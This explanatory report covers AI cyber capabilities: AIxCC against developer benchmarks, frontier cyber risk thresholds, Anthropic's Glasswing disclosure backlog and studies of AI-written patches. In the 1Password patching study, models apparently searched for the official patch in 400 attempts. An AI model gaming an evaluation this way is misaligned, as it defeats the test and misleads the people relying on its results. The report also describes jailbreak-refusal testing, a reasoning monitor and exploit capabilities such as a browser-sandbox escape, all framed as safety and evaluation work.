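The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested complete systems that had to choose where to search, manage a budget and keep running for days. A developer's benchmark, by contrast, usually gives one model one task at a time, and an engineer can restart it if it crashes.

| Test | What the entrant received | What it had to produce | How it scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A puzzle | A flag | By submitting the right text |
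| CyberGym | Old code and a description of a flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | By crashing the old version but not the patched one |
| ExploitGym | Code, a description and a PoV | An exploit | By capturing a flag with the intended flaw |
| AIxCC final | A codebase or a change to one | PoVs, patches, verdicts on reports and bundles | By earning points, less penalties for delay and errors |

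These differences make it meaningless to compare Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym with the finalists' combined 86% in the contest. The finalists were not given descriptions of the flaws, but their figure combines the results of seven systems. The contest's scores also depended heavily on whether a system kept running.

The contest also gave most of its points for repair, which the developers' best-known tests mostly don't measure. Endor Labs has criticized the tests Anthropic highlighted at the launch of Claude Fable 5 for this. In Endor Labs' own test of repairing real code, Fable 5 scored 59.8% for keeping programs working and only 19.0% for security. Endor Labs designed the test and sells security tools, so its figures should be treated with some caution. But the criticism is fair, and a model's skill at exploiting flaws doesn't show whether a maintainer could accept its patches.

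*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, resembles the contest more closely. Agents must find a flaw, prove it exists and patch it, using 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. If developers adopted it, they could compare models on all three tasks without waiting for another contest.

### What a test result leads to

The leading developers have safety frameworks, published policies that tie a model's measured abilities to the safeguards it needs. The finalists used models from three companies, all of which mentioned cyber risks in the first versions of their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 gave cyberattacks as an example of an area where a future model could become a leading threat to national security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed cybersecurity among its risk categories in December 2023, and Google DeepMind's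 Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for it in May 2024.

OpenAI's current rules are the most explicit. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

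In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, the level below Critical. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical, and it confirmed that rating on 1 September.

In addition to the benchmarks, experts led tests in which Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several new flaws to gain full control of an operating system.

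An outside test gives some reason to question the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but reported no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and they tested different systems. OpenAI's two examples show that Astra can defeat some strong defences. A few expert tests are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. If OpenAI was wrong to choose the stricter rating, it erred on the side of caution.

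Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get round this training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another system monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, but initially limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

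The system card for Anthropic's November models, whose order *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows, has one chapter for the tests under Anthropic's scaling policy and a separate one for cyber. This suggests that cyber scores affect how Anthropic releases a model, but without a formal threshold like OpenAI's.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was better than earlier Opus models at finding flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. It therefore let all users search source code for flaws with Opus 5, but kept blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept the division between Fable and Mythos for its strongest model in November.

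Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels," one of which covers serious help with cyberattacks. If a model reaches one of these levels, the September 2025 version requires the company to review the case for the model's safety before releasing it.

### Did the contest cause the testing?

The companies promised to test their models' cyber abilities in July 2023, a few weeks before the White House announced AIxCC, so the announcement could not have prompted the promise. The three frameworks came after the announcement but before the semifinal in August 2024, so the contest's results could not have influenced them. The White House both obtained the promises and launched the contest, probably because it was worried about AI and hacking.

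The best evidence that the contest had some influence is that Team Atlanta's discovery led Google's Big Sleep team to search SQLite. But Google Project Zero was already measuring hacking skill. It had tested Naptime, Big Sleep's predecessor, on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, which had no part in the contest.

The contest affected how Anthropic described the problem. In October 2025 the company wrote that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity and gave AIxCC as its first example. Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in the company's models, and he has also said that the contest inspired their work. Both statements deserve weight because Anthropic had no need to credit a government contest.

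They don't show that the contest started Anthropic's testing, however. According to the same October post, the team had tracked models' cyber skills "for several years" and had used Cybench for over a year. The post also lists other reasons for concern, including criminals' use of Claude and other companies' discoveries of new flaws. Anthropic may have decided to train Sonnet 4.5 for defensive work before it knew the contest's results, since it released the model less than two months after they came out.

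Anthropic's staff had also seen the change firsthand. Keane Lucas of the red team entered Claude in student hacking contests in 2025, at first on a whim. In one, it solved 11 of 20 puzzles in ten minutes. In August that year, Graham told Axios that models would probably soon get much better at security and that developers needed to start using them for defence as well.

The case for influence on OpenAI is weaker. *Path to Astra* explains the Critical rating with benchmarks and expert tests, and discusses the Hugging Face incident at length, but doesn't mention AIxCC. The summaries of Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 name the cyber tests the company relies on, and none comes from AIxCC. It isn't established whether any company's full system card cites the contest.

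The content of those tests also suggests that the contest had little influence on them. AIxCC rewarded repair and didn't require exploits, while developers now focus mainly on exploits. Like the contest, CyberGym and ExploitGym use OSS-Fuzz, but that service is older than all three. According to Decipher, the idea for ExploitGym came from a discussion between a German research group and people at Google in early 2026, and the group then worked with CyberGym's creators, who were planning something similar.

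General progress in AI explains the attention to cyber tests better than the competition does. Anthropic didn't set out to make Mythos Preview good at exploits, and says that its own tests of the model were a main reason for restricting it. The companies also have a commercial reason to measure the skill, because they sell it, and a high score can serve as both a warning and an advertisement. OpenAI published *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November 2026 announcement of its security model, under product news as well as security and safety.

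Even without AIxCC, the companies would almost certainly have tested their models and restricted the strongest ones once those models began writing exploits. Google might have started with a program other than SQLite. Anthropic would have lacked a large public demonstration, by teams it didn't control, that language models could help find and repair flaws in real code. That demonstration probably made the subject seem more urgent, but there is no good evidence of how much sooner anyone acted because of it.

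## Can repair keep up with discovery?

Repair isn't keeping up with discovery in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 possible vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 629 of them. AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws and draft patches, but people still have to check the results, release the repairs and install them. Organisations that search their own code have done better. UK government departments found 407 flaws this way in 2026 and fixed every serious one that they judged exploitable.

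### From finding to protection

Suppose a model finds the missing length check in the wristband program. The hospital is no safer until people have completed five more steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Validate | Reproduce the flaw and decide whether an attacker could use it | Models can reproduce many flaws, but the decision often needs someone who knows the program |
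| Report privately | Tell the maintainers without alerting attackers | Writing a report costs almost nothing, but somebody has to read it |
| Agree a fix | Write, test and review a patch | A draft costs a few dollars, but review still takes an expert's time |
| Release | Publish a corrected version | Attackers can use the patch to find the flaw faster |
| Install | Update every machine that runs the program | Little, for most users |

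The AI Cyber Challenge tested validation and patch drafting, but not whether maintainers would accept the patches or hospitals would install them.

### The volume in 2026

Most publicly known flaws get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a post by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a total of 93,450 CVEs for the year up to 9 November. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) uses VulnCheck figures to report more than 100,000 by mid-November. The two totals may not count exactly the same records, but either is a very large increase. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

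According to Clubic, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. If the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, to about 1,400. Defenders also can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and so which to fix first.

Large companies have responded by releasing many more patches. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. These companies have paid staff who know the code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

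### Counting Anthropic's repairs

The best public data on open-source repairs comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic keeps a ledger of its findings, with a digital fingerprint and a status for each. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck went through the 7,349 entries in the November version. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the count:

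- Anthropic had marked 217 findings as fixed.
- It had reported another 4,866 to maintainers.
- It had not yet reported 193.
- The remaining 2,073 were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled because Anthropic had marked only 15 more flaws as fixed since September. Anthropic had not replied to Poireault by the time the article appeared.

However, Anthropic's (2026) summary dashboard for the same programme gives 629 patched findings, almost three times as many. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that Garrity used the narrower count. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report.

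A delay in the ledger could explain much of the difference. Anthropic doesn't name a finding's project until the disclosure window closes, and it may not mark some flaws as fixed before then. The rules in force in November let it wait up to 135 days after a report before publishing the details. Maintainers had been patching about 100 findings a month, so the 412 missing from the ledger equal about four months of repairs. A delay could account for all of them only if most had waited nearly the full 135 days.

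Careless record-keeping may explain some of the remaining gap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found a similar gap in September, as well as mismatched lists of CVEs. The 629 figure is probably the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, while 217 is the number Anthropic has publicly marked as fixed.

The dashboard's history shows the trend more clearly. A mailing-list message from May preserves part of that history (Openwall, 2026). The September figure for reports is the sum of Garrity's ledger counts.

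| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers patched 208 findings between September and November, about the same monthly rate as over the summer. But Anthropic sent them around 2,800 new reports in the same period, or about 13 for every patch.

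Maintainers had patched 12% of the reports by November, but this figure makes repair look slower than it is because over half the reports were less than two months old. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by early September, maintainers would have patched only 27% of the reports made by then. Some of the unpatched reports may need no repair, because they are false alarms or the maintainers don't regard them as security problems.

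Many findings have not reached a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report everything they have confirmed. Garrity's comparison of the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is therefore unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

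Waiting can lead to duplicated work because other people are searching the same code. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone at Anthropic or its partners had probably wasted time on each of those reports.

### What maintainers receive

Anthropic (2026) argues in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* that maintainers used to get mostly worthless reports from language models and now get good ones, citing a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as evidence. The curl project's experience has been less encouraging.

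In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined five findings from Claude Mythos Preview. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. KIberblick adds that the vulnerability was low-severity and that the checking took hours. By November, Stenberg had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck writes that, of the 34 that curl had published, the project had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. Curl had therefore rejected about three quarters of the reports it had assessed.

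The curl reports don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because that rate applies only to findings that the outside firms reviewed. It also counts duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, mostly without an independent check, and it warns on the dashboard that they may include false positives. VulnCheck links the curl reports to OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that leaves checking to the maintainers who sign up. Curl is only one project, but its experience gives some idea of how much work the review step saves.

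Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Garrity looked at findings that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The contractors who checked Claude's ratings in April had mostly agreed with them. A maintainer may know things that an outside reviewer doesn't, for instance that no attacker can reach the faulty function in normal use. If nearly every finding is marked urgent, the ratings don't help anyone decide what to fix first.

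On 26 October, curl began to require people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. The project blamed an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The change saves the work of handling each of these reports in private, but it also lets attackers read them.

Some researchers hold back findings to avoid overloading maintainers. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, an account of a 2026 conference talk, quotes Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic as saying he had several hundred Linux kernel crashes that he hadn't reported to the kernel's developers because he hadn't had time to check them. This spared the developers many doubtful reports, but any real flaws among the crashes stayed unfixed. OpenAI's later search left a similar backlog of unrepaired kernel flaws.

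Careful checking can raise the share of flaws that get fixed, at least on a small scale. KIberblick's own scanning service reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its staff check every finding and include a reproducible demonstration with each report. KIberblick has an interest in presenting its method well and may have chosen responsive projects. Still, 80% is far higher than any fix rate in Anthropic's data, and KIberblick attributes the difference to the checking rather than the model.

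### Shorter deadlines

Researchers who report a flaw privately usually set a deadline, after which they publish the details whether or not a fix exists. From 2021, Google's Project Zero gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days after a fix for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced a replacement policy in *Policy and Disclosure*, calling the repair times that the old one encouraged "clearly insufficient". Her team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, and other people, including criminals, are more likely to find the same flaws.

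Silvanovich also argues that keeping a flaw's details private for 30 days after a fix no longer protects users. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she suggests planning as if they could do it instantly. The delay might then only make users feel safer than they are.

Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days to fix others, instead of 90 days for all. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) gives the same main reason as Silvanovich, that several people may find the same flaw independently.

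*AI找漏洞太快* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the other changes. Anthropic will ask an outside coordinator to step in if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, down from 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Developers can negotiate more time for critical infrastructure or for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Serious flaws already past the old deadline get another 30 days, and from 1 January Anthropic will publish those that remain unfixed.

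A deadline works by embarrassing an organisation that could fix a flaw but has been slow to do it. It is much less useful when the flaw must be fixed by a volunteer who has 20 reports and two free evenings a week. There is good reason to fix flaws quickly, because if one company's model has found a flaw, another's probably can too. But if maintainers keep patching Anthropic's findings at about 100 a month, the new deadlines will make many flaws public before they are fixed. Users would at least know to protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature.

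### How good are AI patches?

Models that could write reliable patches would save maintainers much of this work. Researchers have tested how well models write patches several times since the competition, with very different results.

| Test | Flaws | Who judged the patches | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Maamari, March 2026 | 64 in Java programs | Automatic tests | 24.8% of patches |
| Team Atlanta, early 2026 | The 63 from the contest's final | Automatic tests, then people | 57% to 71% of flaws |
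| 1Password, August 2026 | Six complex, recent ones | Mostly the two models under test | 26.0% of patches |

In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of coding agent and model. Each agent received the code, an input that caused a crash and the crash report. Each agent had up to three attempts, and received the error whenever a patch failed the automatic checks. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

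The best combinations of model and agent correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, and the weakest about 36. In the earlier laboratory test on the same flaws, Claude Code with an older model had repaired 33. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. But between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, a danger that had also appeared in the earlier tests.

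The most common mistake was changing the program's normal behavior. Several agents added a missing check but made the function stop early, which skipped work it still had to do. Others treated the symptom, such as by enlarging a buffer without correcting the calculation that overflowed it. In the Java logging library Log4j2, many agents still allowed a dangerous kind of lookup for certain protocols, when the correct fix was to disable it.

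*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password-manager company 1Password, reports a harder test. The test used six serious flaws from spring 2026, in programs including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The flaws were recent enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training, and each official fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

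The two models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards for vetted security users. The company tested each model on every flaw with nine versions of the instructions in three working environments, running each combination 20 times. This gave 540 patches per flaw from each model and 6,480 in total. The company excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

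Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or did both. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the instructions included carefully checked information about the flaw, and fell to 15% when they included wrong information about the cause or the fix.

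More than a third of the patches that did close the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker's text could reach a component that ran it as code. Both models often patched this by filtering certain characters from the text first. An attacker might find a character that the filter had missed, so the proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one.

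### Why the results differ

Team Atlanta and 1Password used different kinds of flaws. Team Atlanta wanted a broad range, and some of the contest's flaws were deliberately easy, while 1Password picked only flaws with complicated fixes. Team Atlanta's agents also always had a crash they could reliably reproduce, whereas 1Password deliberately gave some of its models false information, as a mistaken developer or scanner might.

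The two figures also measure different things. Team Atlanta's is the share of flaws that an agent had repaired after up to three attempts, whereas 1Password's is the share of all individual patches, including those written under the worst conditions. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full paper on the 1Password test, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain that each model graded its own patches and the other's, and people reviewed the disagreements. A mistake that both models overlooked may therefore have gone into the results. After publication, critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings might have held the models back.

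*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 patches and found almost the same rate as 1Password, but it used only automatic checks, which tend to pass some bad patches. The similar rates may be a coincidence, because the two tests had little in common.

Companies' own totals look better because they usually count patches after people have removed the bad ones. Google's count of CodeMender's fixes, for instance, leaves out drafts that its reviewers rejected. But most of OpenAI's 948 kernel patches were proposals that the kernel's developers had yet to accept. Human reviewers can also miss problems. The 1Password paper examines two patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet and argues that its testing tool would have exposed their limitations.

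None of the tests supports sending a model's patches straight to users. Even if two in three drafts are right, a maintainer still has to read each one closely, because the good and bad drafts look alike. Each attempt in 1Password's test cost between $2 and $3, or about $10 per clean patch. That is a low price, but it doesn't include the work of identifying which patches are clean.

A partial solution is to let a model compare several attempts. Team Atlanta collected patches from different agents and asked a model to choose the best, without telling it which were correct. The model's choices usually did at least as well as the best single agent, and three candidates were enough. Anthropic told 1Password that checks should rely more on running the patched program and less on reading the code, and that experts should keep the final decision for now.

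### What happened to the competition's systems?

DARPA hoped that maintainers would adopt the finalists' systems, and by March 2026 it had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million in follow-up prizes.

The evidence of adoption is weaker than that sum suggests. The prizes went to the finalists, and in nearly all the documented successes since the contest, a team ran its own system on somebody else's project and reported what it found. These successes are good evidence that the systems work on real software when their builders operate them, but there is little public evidence that maintainers run the systems themselves.

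Cost is a barrier. The seven teams spent an average of about $51,000 each in the final, or around $1,100 per scored challenge, even though several systems did not run for the whole contest. A company could easily afford that to scan an important product, but many volunteer projects have no budget.

The systems are also hard to set up. Each finalist managed its own cloud infrastructure and had months of practice with it. Zhang and colleagues report that one Wireshark challenge took over eight minutes to build, and that the harnesses for another took more than 20 gigabytes of space. A maintainer would need to learn to run and repair dozens of connected components.

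Finally, the systems need a project to have harnesses and build instructions in the OSS-Fuzz format. If a project doesn't already use OSS-Fuzz, somebody has to write them before the search can begin.

Team Atlanta is trying to address some of these problems with OSS-CRS, an open-source platform for the parts of cyber reasoning systems. The team has rewritten its patching agents and patch selector as separate OSS-CRS components, so a maintainer who already has a crash could try them without installing all of Atlantis. Team Atlanta plans to update the components as coding agents improve. It does not say how many projects use them.

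Simpler tools may overtake the contest's systems before those systems are widely adopted. Carlini searched the kernel with a script of a few lines that pointed Claude Code at one file after another. Projects that join OSS Scanner get free, periodic scans from Anthropic's strongest models and avoid most of the setup, but they still have to check the results. Anthropic's support for open-source security has also come mainly as credits, with $35 million for its Defender Advantage Fund compared with $4 million in direct donations through Project Glasswing. Credits pay for more scans and draft patches but not for people to review them.

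### When the finder is also the fixer

The UK government avoided many of these problems by searching its own code. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) held weekly hackathons in which staff used AI models to scan public code from nine departments. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 407 findings, some of which would have let an attacker skip a login or run code on a server.

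The departments fixed every critical and high-risk flaw they assessed as exploitable, and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. They didn't necessarily fix all 407, because some findings were already known and other protections kept attackers from using them. Muncaster doesn't give the number of repairs, so the result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 629.

Model use cost only £13,000, or about £32 per finding, but that figure excludes staff time, which was probably the larger expense. GC3 let each team build its own tools. One team ran conventional scanners first, then had models combine the findings into possible attacks and check whether those attacks would work. Another used six agents in sequence, each checking the previous one's conclusions. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a fixed process, much as Trail of Bits had done in the contest.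 GC3 also found that many leading models were similarly good at scanning, and that human expertise made more difference than the choice of model.

The departments' main advantage was that they controlled every step needed to protect users. Their staff could ask a colleague what a piece of code was for, which settles many false alarms. They could rank flaws using existing procedures and did not have to persuade strangers to take reports seriously. A department that runs its own online service can also install the repair itself, which protects every user from the flaw. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes a similar case, although "issues" may include problems much smaller than vulnerabilities.

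Even in the hackathons, the agents produced findings faster than people could check them, and GC3 said its next big job was review and patching. Open-source maintainers are also short of reviewers, and they have less control than GC3 over who installs their fixes.
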